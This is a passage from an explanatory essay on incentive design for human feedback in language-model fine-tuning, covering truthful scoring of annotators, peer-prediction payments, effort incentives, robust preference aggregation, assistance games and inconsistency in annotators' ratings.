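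Fake accounts are another problem for public feedback, because anyone who can open two accounts can do what B did. Votes and medians are also vulnerable, but under those rules an extra account adds only one vote.

Payments look more realistic in the setting Sun and colleagues describe, where a few organisations with contracts and budgets share the cost of a model. The company knows who they are, and each has enough influence to gain from lying. For feedback from the public, a median or a vote on each question is easier to run and explain, although it gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one.

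## What if annotators care about pay or influence and not about how the model behaves?

Medians and VCG payments deal with people who want the finished model to suit them. A freelancer who labels answers for a living may never use the model. She has no reason to push it in any direction, but she also has no reason to tell the truth, or even read the answers, unless the developer's rule rewards it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* cites studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where many workers lied on screening questions to get better-paid work.

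In this game an annotator's type is what she believes to be true, and her payoff is money or standing. The developer has to compare her report with the truth, if it comes out later, or with other people's reports.

### Scoring reports against the truth

Hao and Duan set up a game of the first kind in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, and extended it in May 2026 to mobile apps such as the navigation service Waze. Each round has four steps:

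1. The developer shows every annotator a batch of prompts with two answers each.
2. For each prompt, an annotator privately believes with probability b that the first answer is the better one. She reports a number r between 0 and 1, which may differ from b.
3. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the language model on it.
4. The developer finds out which answer was really better, and cuts each annotator's weight in proportion to her squared error.

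Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Let y be 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if it wasn't. An annotator with weight w then has a new weight of

w × (1 − α × the average of (r − y)² over the batch),

where α is a small number called the step size. She wants the largest possible sum of weights over all the rounds, which can represent either influence or pay.

Her expected squared error on a prompt is (r − b)² + b(1 − b). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports her belief. With a belief of 0.7, her expected error is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. Reporting her belief minimizes her expected error whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The argument extends to many rounds as long as the outcome of one round doesn't change how accurate she expects to be in later ones.

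The result depends on squaring the error. If the developer used the absolute error |r − y|, an annotator with a belief of 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, showed that experts do best under absolute error by reporting 0 or 1. They also showed that experts do best by reporting honestly under squared error with the same update rule, so Hao and Duan's honesty result applies this earlier result to language models.

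Even with squared error, the formula for the weights can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan prove this for Hedge, a popular alternative that multiplies each weight by exp(−η(r − y)²), where η is the step size. With η = 1, an annotator with a belief of 0.7 does best to report about 0.81.

Both of their papers use the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%, as an example of lying for influence. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers, whom they cite for it, say forecasters do this because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. A forecaster who wanted a high weight under squared error would not do this, because announcing 25% raises her expected error from 0.0475 to 0.0875.

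### How quickly does the rule find the best annotator?

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the developer's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single annotator, chosen in hindsight. With N annotators and T rounds, the regret of their rule is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). This bound grows like √T, so the regret per round goes to zero. Under plain averaging or the median, regret can grow like T, in which case the regret per round does not go to zero.

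Suppose one of five annotators is always certain and right, and the other four are always certain and wrong. The average report is then off by 0.8 in every round and the median by 1.

| Rule | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Regret after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 640 | 64,000 |
| Median | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Weights cut by squared error | at most 85 | at most 851 |

This is close to a worst case for averaging and the median. If 100 annotators instead each judge correctly 70% of the time, independently, and honestly report 0.7 for the answer they favour, each has an expected squared error of 0.21. The average report has an expected squared error of 0.18 and the median 0.09, because independent mistakes cancel out. Learning whom to trust helps most when a few annotators are much better than the rest.

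The 2026 paper adds a version in which the developer hears from only one annotator per round, chosen with probability proportional to her weight. Hao and Duan state that its regret also grows like √T, but this can't be right in general. Weights never fall below a fixed floor. The weight of any annotator who keeps making errors falls towards that floor, and once all the weights are near it, the developer chooses each annotator with almost equal probability. For example, with five annotators and 100,000 planned rounds, if the best annotator's squared error averages 0.1 and the others' 0.3, the developer picks the best one only about 23% of the time by the end.

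### The experiments

Neither paper tested the rule on people. For the 2024 paper, Hao and Duan took prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, and generated the annotators' preferences and the correct answers at random. With five simulated annotators and 100 rounds, more accurate annotators ended up with higher weights. With 100 annotators, the average regret fell towards zero under their rule but not under averaging or the median.

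The first simulation in the 2026 paper had five workers, the best of whom was never off by more than 0.1. After 500 rounds, she had over 90% of the total weight. In the version with one report per round, the developer chose her nearly 80% of the time after 2,500 rounds. Her errors were too small to bring her near the floor, so this test could not reveal the problem with that version.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy. The "workers" were radio receivers, whose beliefs came from measurements in a dataset of about 500,000 transmissions. Their rule had the highest win rate of the methods they tried, and the median came second. However, they define the win rate as the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong, so it doesn't account for questions that the original model got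 right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong.

### Influence is a share of the total

In step 3 the developer divides by the sum of all the weights, so an annotator's influence is her share of the total. Hao and Duan's honesty proof, however, is about her raw weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that shares describe people's incentives better, because doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. They show that the same update rule no longer guarantees honest reporting when people care about their shares.

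In their example, one annotator thinks the two answers are equally likely to be better, while all the others report a probability of 0 that the first is better. If the first answer turns out to be better, the others lose weight, so any extra weight she has raises her share of the total by more than it would if the second were better. She therefore gains by reporting more than 0.5. With two other annotators and a step size of 0.5, her best report is about 0.53. With a step size of 0.05, it is about 0.504, very close to her true belief. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a similar result for a closely related rule, under which worthwhile misreports shrink like 1/√T as the number of rounds T grows.

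Freeman and colleagues also found a way to make honesty exactly optimal. Their rule compares each annotator's error ℓᵢ with the weighted average error ℓ̄ and changes her share πᵢ to

πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)).

The gains and losses cancel, so the shares still add up to 1 and the developer never has to rescale them. An annotator's new share falls linearly as her squared error rises, so she again wants the smallest expected error. Regret is at most 2√(T ln N), slightly below Hao and Duan's bound. The rule had nearly the same regret as the standard one on forecasts of American football games that people had submitted to the website FiveThirtyEight.

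Under this rule, honesty is the best strategy only for annotators who look one round ahead. An annotator who plans further can sometimes gain by lying, because today's outcome also changes the other annotators' shares, though the gains were very small in Freeman and colleagues' examples. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solves this problem with lotteries. For each past round, the developer picks one annotator at random and gives her a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is her error in that round. The developer then follows whoever has the fewest points.

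Honesty is best here because at most one person can get a penalty point in each round, so an outcome that penalizes an annotator can't also help her by penalizing her rivals. This holds only if she believes that the rounds are independent. Exact honesty also increases regret, which grows roughly like √(TN) instead of √(T ln N). With 100 annotators, that is nearly five times as much, ignoring constants. When the developer hears only one report per round, Komiyama and colleagues' bound grows like T^(2/3), and they suspect that no honest rule can do better.

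### What if the annotator has a stake, or there is no truth to find?

Hao and Duan describe annotators as wanting to pull the model towards their own preferences, but in their game an annotator's payoff is only her weight. An annotator who cares about the model's behaviour will also want to use that weight to influence it. With five annotators and 500 rounds, their formula sets α at about 0.05. Someone with a belief of 0.7 who reports 1 for a whole batch lowers her expected weight by about 0.5%, and with a fifth of the total weight she moves the average report by 0.06. She loses nothing by lying in the last round, because there is no later weight to lose. She could therefore report honestly for most of the training to build up a large share of the weight, then use it to influence the model by lying near the end. Longer training reduces the weight she loses with each lie, since α shrinks as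 the number of rounds, T, grows.

The rule also requires the developer to eventually observe the truth. Traffic reports can be checked, for example, because California's transport department has nearly 40,000 sensors in the road surface, and their readings reach outside companies after a delay. The check can be imperfect. If it is wrong 10% of the time, an annotator with a belief of 0.7 does best to report 0.66, and Hao and Duan prove that the distortion never exceeds the error rate.

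This approach is harder to apply to values. In the 2024 paper, the correct answer is whichever one customers prefer once they use the model. If 70% of customers like short answers, an annotator who prefers long ones should still report 0.7 for the short answer. The rule pays her to forecast other people's tastes, not to report her own. That may be what a company wants, but it can't settle a question on which customers are divided.

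### Why the two papers disagree about the median

The 2024 paper calls the median untruthful. The 2026 paper accepts the classic result that the median is truthful when people have single-peaked preferences, although its conclusion still lists it among the untruthful methods. The claims that the median is truthful and untruthful are compatible because they assume different payoffs.

Suppose three annotators believe 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. If each wants the result to be close to her own number, honesty is a dominant strategy, as explained earlier. In the 2024 argument, each instead wants her own report to be the one the developer picks. If all three are honest, the annotator who believes 0.7 has no chance of being picked, but she can tie with the middle annotator by reporting 0.6. If all three report the same number, each has an equal chance, and anyone who changes her report has none. It is therefore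 an equilibrium for all three to report the same number, for any number between 0 and 1, whatever they believe.

A developer who pays a bonus to whoever supplied the median would create this problem. One who pays a flat fee would not.

### Paying annotators to agree

When the truth never comes out, the developer can only compare annotators with each other. Suppose two raters each judge correctly 80% of the time which of two answers is better, and the first answer is better in half of all tasks. The developer pays each of them 1 if they agree. Honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability

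0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Honesty is an equilibrium because a rater's own judgement is the best guide to what an honest colleague will say. It is also an equilibrium for both raters to always choose the first answer, since they then always agree and earn 1 without reading anything. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) notes that workers can collude to reach this second equilibrium.

Peer prediction means paying people based on other people's reports. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a version that uses several tasks. The developer pays raters for agreeing on the same task, minus the rate at which their answers match on unrelated tasks. Honest raters agree on the same task 68% of the time and match on unrelated tasks half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. Raters who always choose the first answer match on every task, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

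The subtraction also gives raters a reason to report unusual judgements. Suppose the first answer is better in 95% of tasks, but a rater judges that the second is better this time. She should still think that an honest colleague will choose the first with probability 0.70, so a simple bonus for agreement pays her more, on average, for hiding her judgement. The subtraction corrects this by taking away the rate at which her colleague chooses each answer across all tasks, which is 77% for the first and 23% for the second. Her expected bonus is then 0.70 − 0.77 = −0.07 if she chooses the first answer and 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 if she chooses the second.

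*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the idea to more than two possible labels. Under its payments, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and raters who don't look at the task earn strictly less. Some dishonest equilibria can still pay as much as honesty. In the example, two raters who both reverse every judgement also earn 0.18, and the developer can't tell them from honest raters without outside information. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) points out that such results also assume each rater uses the same strategy on every task.

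#### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Subtracting the agreement rate on unrelated tasks removes the reward for giving the same answer every time, but raters can still earn more by sharing a shortcut based on something other than quality, such as length. If both choose the longer answer, they always agree on the same task and agree half the time on unrelated tasks. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest work, and it takes them a second.

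*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that this is a general problem. If raters can observe several signals, no peer-prediction scheme that works without knowledge of the setting can always make honesty the most attractive equilibrium. Combining such a scheme with occasional checks against the truth doesn't help much either. Paying raters only for their performance on the checks requires fewer checks, because the developer then only has to motivate each rater individually, rather than move a whole group away from a profitable equilibrium.

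#### Payments for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method treats all tasks as alike, but comparisons are linked. Someone who prefers answer X to Y and Y to Z will probably prefer X to Z. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses these links to set the payments. One rater compares X with Y, a second compares Z with Y, and a third compares Z with X. If the first rater chooses X, she receives 2 if the second chooses Z over Y, and loses 2 if the third chooses Z over X. If she chooses Y, she receives 2 if the second chooses Y over Z, and loses 2 if the third chooses X over Z. The reasoning is that if X is better than Y, Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X.

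For example, suppose every ranking of the three answers is equally likely to be the true one, and raters order each pair correctly 80% of the time. A rater who prefers X expects the second rater to choose Z with probability 0.56 and the third to choose Z with probability 0.44. On average, she therefore earns 0.24 if she answers honestly and loses 0.24 if she lies. If all raters always choose the answer listed first, they earn 0.

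Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that if the others are honest, a rater who changes strategy earns less. No other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more, and the only one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reverses every judgement. They also tested the payments on people's recorded preferences for sushi and music. The data didn't fully satisfy their assumptions, but honest reports still earned more than dishonest ones.

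Their theorem assumes that raters are imperfect judges of one underlying order. In the earlier three-answer example, raters really want different things, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Only 30% of people prefer C to B, while 60% prefer C to A. A rater who honestly chooses A over B therefore expects 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.6, while choosing B would earn her 0.6. On each of the three pairs, raters in the majority expect to lose by telling the truth and gain by lying.

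In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, proposed a payment scheme made for RLHF, in which annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to be honest. They name three requirements:

- uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, which by its name should rule out equilibria where nobody looks at the answers
- ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a form of Bayesian incentive compatibility
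- effort competitiveness, which concerns whether working hard pays.

They hoped to prove that their mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, meets all three. No proof seems to have appeared since.

### Paying for effort

An honest annotator may still not bother to look closely. Under squared error, an annotator who skips the task and reports 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, while one who studies it and becomes 80% sure has an expected error of 0.16. Studying therefore raises expected pay by 0.09 times the amount the developer deducts per unit of error, and that increase has to make up for the time studying takes.

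AI assistance makes it harder to use pay to motivate annotators to put in effort. Many annotators now start from a label that an AI suggests and correct it if necessary. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies a worker who can accept the suggestion or spend effort checking it. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so a bonus for accuracy rewards checking less as the AI improves.

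In their simplest case, a worker who puts in effort e catches a fraction e of the AI's mistakes, at a cost of e²/2. If she is paid R for each correct label, her best choice is e = pR, where p is the AI's error rate. To get her to catch 80% of the mistakes, the developer has to pay 8 per correct label if the AI errs 10% of the time, and 80 if it errs 1% of the time. More complicated payment rules can slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that if payment depends only on accuracy, the amount needed still rises without limit as p approaches zero. They say this also applies to payments for agreeing with other workers.

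Their solution is to plant mistakes. In a random fraction ρ of tasks, the developer replaces the AI's suggestion with a wrong one and pays the worker a bonus B if she corrects it. The effort that is best for her is now e = ρB, which doesn't depend on how good the AI is. With mistakes planted in a tenth of the tasks and a bonus of 8, she again catches 80% of mistakes.

| How often the AI errs | Expected pay per task, bonus for accuracy | Expected pay per task, planted mistakes |
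|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 79.84 | 0.64 |

The workers must not be able to recognise the planted mistakes without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past errors. They tested the method on a political survey and on protein data, where it reached the same statistical precision as other methods for roughly 70% to 80% less money. But they simulated the workers' effort with the formulas above, so the experiments don't show how real workers would respond.

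The method also requires tasks with a known right answer. A developer can plant an answer that ignores the question and see whether the annotator rejects it. This shows whether she is paying attention, but it doesn't give her a reason to be honest about which of two good answers she prefers.

#### Unpaid users

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who get no pay and write their own prompts, so there is nowhere to plant a test question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

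1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Attentiveness runs from 0, for someone who clicks at random, to 1. An algorithm estimates it from each user's record, and the developer then trains only on labels from attentive users.

Suppose μ is 0.7 and half of all users are fully attentive while the other half click at random. A user who picks the stronger model 7 times out of 10 is attentive with probability 0.69, and one who picks it 70 times out of 100 is almost certainly attentive. These estimates give users no incentive to take care, but they let the developer discard labels from those who don't.

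For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. That assumption can fail when tastes differ. A careful user who picks each model half the time because she likes the weaker model's style has the same record as someone who clicks at random, so the filter would remove her labels too. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, but the developer would then need to know how often careful users in each group prefer the stronger model.

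## What if the prior is wrong, or people do not play the equilibrium?

Most of the equilibria described so far require that all players share one correct prior, that each player works out a best response to the others, and that each person has a preference to report. These assumptions are stronger than those behind Cai and Li's filter for careless users.

### What each player thinks the others think

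In the averaging game with two annotators, one with ideal θ reports 2θ − m, where m is the average report she expects from her colleague. Under the shared prior, m is 1/2. Suppose her colleague has heard that she likes blunt criticism and expects her to report 0.7. His best reply then averages 0.4. If she knows what he has heard, her report for an ideal of 0.6 rises from 0.7 to 0.8 because her view of what he believes about her has changed, even though her view of what he wants is the same.

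She may also wonder what he thinks she thinks, and so on. Each extra step of this reasoning halves the effect of a mistake in a group of two, but reduces it by only a tenth in a group of ten. After five steps, a mistake of 0.2 in someone's expected report shrinks to 0.006 in the pair and to 0.12 in the group of ten. With ten annotators, the best report is 10θ − 9m, so an error of 0.12 can move a report from one end of the scale to the other.

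Game theorists call such a chain a belief hierarchy. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a space that contains all of these hierarchies, and *Data as Commodity* (2025) explains the steps. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over the unknown facts, here what the colleague wants. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over those facts and the colleague's first-order beliefs. The levels must be coherent, so if an annotator thinks it 60% likely that her colleague wants blunt criticism, her second-order beliefs must also give that a total probability of 60%. Continuing through every level gives the universal type space, in which a type is a complete coherent hierarchy. *Data as Commodity* calls this the right general answer but useless for computation, since the second level already consists of distributions over a continuum.

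A common prior makes the hierarchy of beliefs simple enough to solve. Its defenders argue that people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any disagreement must come from private information. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (2008) asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

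Surveys of annotators couldn't settle whether people share a common prior. Lipman (2003) showed that if players agree about what is possible, some model with a common prior matches their beliefs up to any given finite level. But the levels a survey leaves unchecked may still matter, because equilibrium outcomes can be sensitive to small changes in higher-order beliefs, as Mueller (2020) notes.

Experience doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* cites a 2004 result by Dekel and colleagues that, in many games, players who start from inconsistent priors can settle into behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium. Learning leads to equilibrium if players see each other's actions and have independent types that affect only their own payoffs, but annotators rarely see each other's labels.

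### Rules that do not need the prior

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson complained that game theory relied on common knowledge that real participants don't have, and said it would approach reality only by repeatedly weakening those assumptions. In a standard illustration, which the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) mentions, a designer who knows how participants' values are correlated can usually take all their gains.

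Suppose two hospitals share a fine-tuned model. Each values it highly or only a little, with equal probability, and their values match 70% of the time. The company wants to charge each hospital its full value, so it has to stop hospitals from understating that value. It requires any hospital that reports a low value to accept a bet, which pays 3 if the other hospital also reports a low value and costs 7 if it reports a high one. An honest hospital's expected gain from the bet is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, while a lying hospital expects to lose 4. But if the values match only 60% of the time, an honest hospital that reports a low value expects to lose 1 and would do better to stay out.

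A developer who doesn't know the prior could ask the participants for it. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) describes the textbook method, in which everyone reports the prior and the designer punishes them all if the reports differ, and otherwise uses the best rule for the reported prior. This requires the participants to agree exactly on the prior. They could also all report the same false prior, since nobody would gain by being the only one to report a different one.

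Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, asked what a designer can achieve if honesty has to be an equilibrium whatever the participants believe about each other. They found that when each person's payoff depends only on her own type and the outcome, honesty must be a dominant strategy, which makes the rule strategyproof. This is because a person might be certain that the others have some particular combination of preferences, and honesty must be her best choice whichever combination that is.

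Sometimes a person's payoff also depends on what others know, as when annotators want a model to be accurate and each knows different facts. The requirement is then weaker, since honesty only has to remain best for someone who has learned everybody's type, provided the others are honest. According to *Robust Mechanism Design*, these equivalences hold if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, or if payments are unrestricted. They can fail when payments have to balance.

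In the earlier comparison of rules for two annotators, a developer without the right prior has to give up expected-externality payments and choose between the median, which serves the pair less well, and VCG payments, which take money from them. If people can rank three or more answers in any order and nobody pays, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem means the developer has to give up much more.

Mueller cites work by Chung and Ely in which wanting to avoid relying on such details can still justify dominant-strategy rules. A designer who judges each rule by how it performs under the least favorable beliefs people could have may find none better than a dominant-strategy rule.

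When reports are averaged, dropping the prior can even help. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a rule that takes the median of n annotators' reports and n − 1 fixed votes spaced evenly along the scale. This gives the same result as averaging does when the annotators know each other's ideals. With ten annotators, the fixed votes are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Like the plain median, this rule keeps a group whose members all want 0.6 from pushing the model to 1.

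### Preparing for the worst case

A designer can also replace the prior with a set of possibilities and choose the option with the best worst-case result. The same survey contrasts Western mechanism design, which mostly maximised expected results, with a Soviet school that from the late 1960s described uncertainty by a set of values and looked for guaranteed results. Zhang and Zhou (2025) argue for robust rules when uncertainty is too complex for anyone to assign probabilities.

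Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, apply this idea to Nash learning from human feedback. That method treats the estimated preference probabilities as exact, although a 52% majority could easily be an accident of sampling. Ahmed and colleagues instead consider every preference model whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate, summed over all pairs of answers, is at most ρ. Turning a 52% majority into a tie takes a divergence of 0.0008, a 60% majority 0.02 and a 70% majority 0.09. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, C beats A by 60 to 40 in the estimate. A ρ of 0.05 would allow for A beating C, but not for B beating A.

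The robust policy π solves

max over π of the minimum, over ν and p, of J(π, ν; p),

where ν is a rival policy, p is a preference model in the set, and J is π's win rate against ν under p, adjusted by penalties (weighted by τ) that keep both policies near the starting model. If people's true preferences are in the set, π's value against any rival is at least the value of this maximum.

Finding the worst rival and the worst preference model together is computationally hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore replace the limit ρ with a price on divergence, which gives a game with four players:

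- the policy, which wants a high value
- a rival policy, which wants a low one
- an adversary, which alters the preferences to help the rival
- a price-setter on the policy's side, which charges the adversary for moving away from the estimate.

The value of this substitute game never exceeds that of the original, apart from a small adjustment that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. The policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it. A gap of up to ρ times the lowest permitted penalty weight may remain, and the proof requires that weight to be at least 1/(4τ). With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the paper's values for its small games, the permitted gap is at least 1, the full range of a win rate. A further assumption removes the gap, but Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments do not verify any guarantee.

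#### The experiments

The first test used 60 small games with three answers each. The majority preferences formed a cycle, with one narrow majority of 51.5% to 54% and two of 75% to 90%. Under the worst preferences within a distance of 0.2, the policy trained with ρ = 0.2 had a value 0.031 higher than that of ordinary Nash learning and within 0.0014 of the best possible. The policy trained with ρ = 0.4 was too cautious for small errors, and did worse on average than the ordinary method when the preferences moved by at most 0.1.

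The paper describes the two large majorities as out of the adversary's reach, but by its own measure of distance, a 75% majority is only 0.14 from a tie. At ρ = 0.2, the adversary could erase one of the large majorities in about a quarter of such games.

In the next test, a policy chose among eight continuations of a film review. Ahmed and colleagues simulated three groups of annotators, who liked detail, brevity or balance, and trained the policies on an equal mixture of the groups. They then varied the groups' shares. The robust policy did at least as well as the ordinary one for 77% to 99% of the new mixtures, depending on the settings. These percentages include ties and do not measure the size of the difference. The smallest training radius did best.

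Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, using two values of ρ, and had three other language models judge the summaries. In five of the six combinations of ρ and judge, the judge preferred the robust model's summaries 58% to 73% of the time. The sixth was a tie at 49%. This tests whether the method still works when the judge changes, but no people judged the summaries.

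#### Worst case or average?

Suppose the share of users who want short answers could be anything from 40% to 70%, and the AI can't ask. A Bayesian developer who considers every share in that range equally likely expects 55% and has the AI always give the short answer. That suits 55% of users on average and 40% in the worst case. A developer who prepares for the worst case has the AI toss a coin, which suits half the users whatever the share is. If the range were 55% to 70%, both developers would have the AI always give the short answer. Preparing for the worst case changes the AI's behaviour only if the best answer changes somewhere within the range.

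The Bayesian average is the better choice when good evidence supports the prior and the errors are as likely to help as to hurt. Planning for the worst case makes more sense when nobody can defend a particular prior, or when a mistake would be irreversible. Training adds another reason for caution. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models* that a language model trained against a preference model drifts towards answers the preference model overrates, so the errors build up instead of averaging out.

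But someone still has to choose ρ, and that choice partly serves as a prior. If the set is too small, it may exclude the truth, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The kind of programming error Carey described could fall outside any reasonable set.

Formenti and colleagues suggest spending the effort on better labels. They train several preference models and look for comparisons on which they disagree. One language model writes an answer meant to cause little disagreement. Another sees that answer and writes an alternative meant to cause as much disagreement as possible. People can then label these pairs. In small tests with an artificial judge, disagreement was a useful sign of error, although preference models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

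Collecting more labels removes uncertainty about what people think, but not disagreement among them. A preference probability of 0.6 may mean that 60% of annotators prefer an answer, or that the developer is 60% confident that one person prefers it. Formenti and colleagues argue that decisions should be based on the second reading. An assistant could then raise that confidence by asking the person.

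### Do people teach?

In the best equilibria of assistance games, the human chooses actions that teach the AI, and the AI interprets them as teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the AI is wrong about whether the human is teaching. Their literal human is the expert from the earlier experiments, and their pedagogic robot is the pragmatic robot. When the human does teach, they choose actions that inform a literal robot.

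They proved that in any game with shared payoffs, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. teaching human, pedagogic robot
2. teaching human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot.

The proof has three steps. With a teaching human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it is the best response to her. With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a literal one, by definition. With a literal human, the literal robot is the best response.

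In the earlier block-building game, a human who wants the tall shape teaches by always placing her block on top. If the robot starts out 20% confident that she wants the wide shape, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching human | 1.6 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is safer, and its worst result is better, 1.6 against the pedagogic robot's 1.2. But choosing the wrong robot lowers the payoff by 0.4 whether or not the human teaches, so the pedagogic robot earns more on average if over half of the humans teach. The theorem therefore helps a designer who prepares for the worst case, while a Bayesian designer needs to know how many people teach.

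They looked for an answer in an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles had three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points when stepped on. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would watch their path, and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot then had to infer which colours were safe.

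The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than the literal one. The teaching model fit only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. So real people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

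A model that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily solve this, because it can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observed actions. One model of the human makes the observed actions four times as probable as another model does, but assigns the true goals a lower probability, 0.125 against 0.148. Its predictive advantage comes from an action that reveals the goal under either model, and it is worse at inferring the goal from the ambiguous action.

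### Noisy choices and missed inferences

Economists have also changed the definition of equilibrium to allow for imperfect reasoning. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, people choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, and everyone allows for everyone else's mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form, but it uses how much a person likes an answer rather than what she gains by choosing it.

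Mistakes on both sides can destroy communication. Take the game with two answer lengths, now with each length equally likely to be the one the user wants. In equilibrium, the user names the right length with probability p and the AI does as told with the same probability, where

p = σ(λ(2p − 1)).

With λ = 4, the most informative solution has p = 0.98, and the answer fits 96% of the time. With λ = 3, it fits 87% of the time. At λ = 2 or below, the only solution is p = 1/2, so the messages carry no information. Yet a player with λ = 2 would, 88% of the time, choose a payoff of 1 over a payoff of 0. Communication collapses because each side's mistakes reduce what the other gains by being careful. An AI that always does as told prevents this collapse, and its answer fits 88% of the time when the user has λ = 2.

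Cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, describes people who choose well given their beliefs but underestimate how much other people's actions reveal. A parameter χ measures the error. At χ = 0 the result is an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and at χ = 1 players act as though the others' actions did not depend on their types.

Cursed reasoning can lower the payoff in off-switch games. In the file-deletion game, the AI did best by asking only about modern code, so asking revealed which code it had. Suppose legacy code on version 1.0 is worth 6 instead of 3. A user on version 1.0 who draws the inference refuses, because modern code would give her −5. A fully cursed user ignores what the question reveals, averages 6 and −5, expects to gain 0.5, and agrees. The average payoff then falls from 2.5 to 1.25, the same as if the AI asked about both kinds of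 code.

### Is there a type to report?

These models assign types even to people who reason badly, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled preference for a label to express. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of those 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person had no opinion, and 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice.

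In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and a prompt's wording could affect its rating. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 such comparisons.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-average consistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, so their errors didn't cancel out. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing people, but removing half the annotators would move the average by only about half as much.)

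The filtered labels may not be closer to what people value. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from ratings at the ends of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

#### Whose judgement does the developer want?

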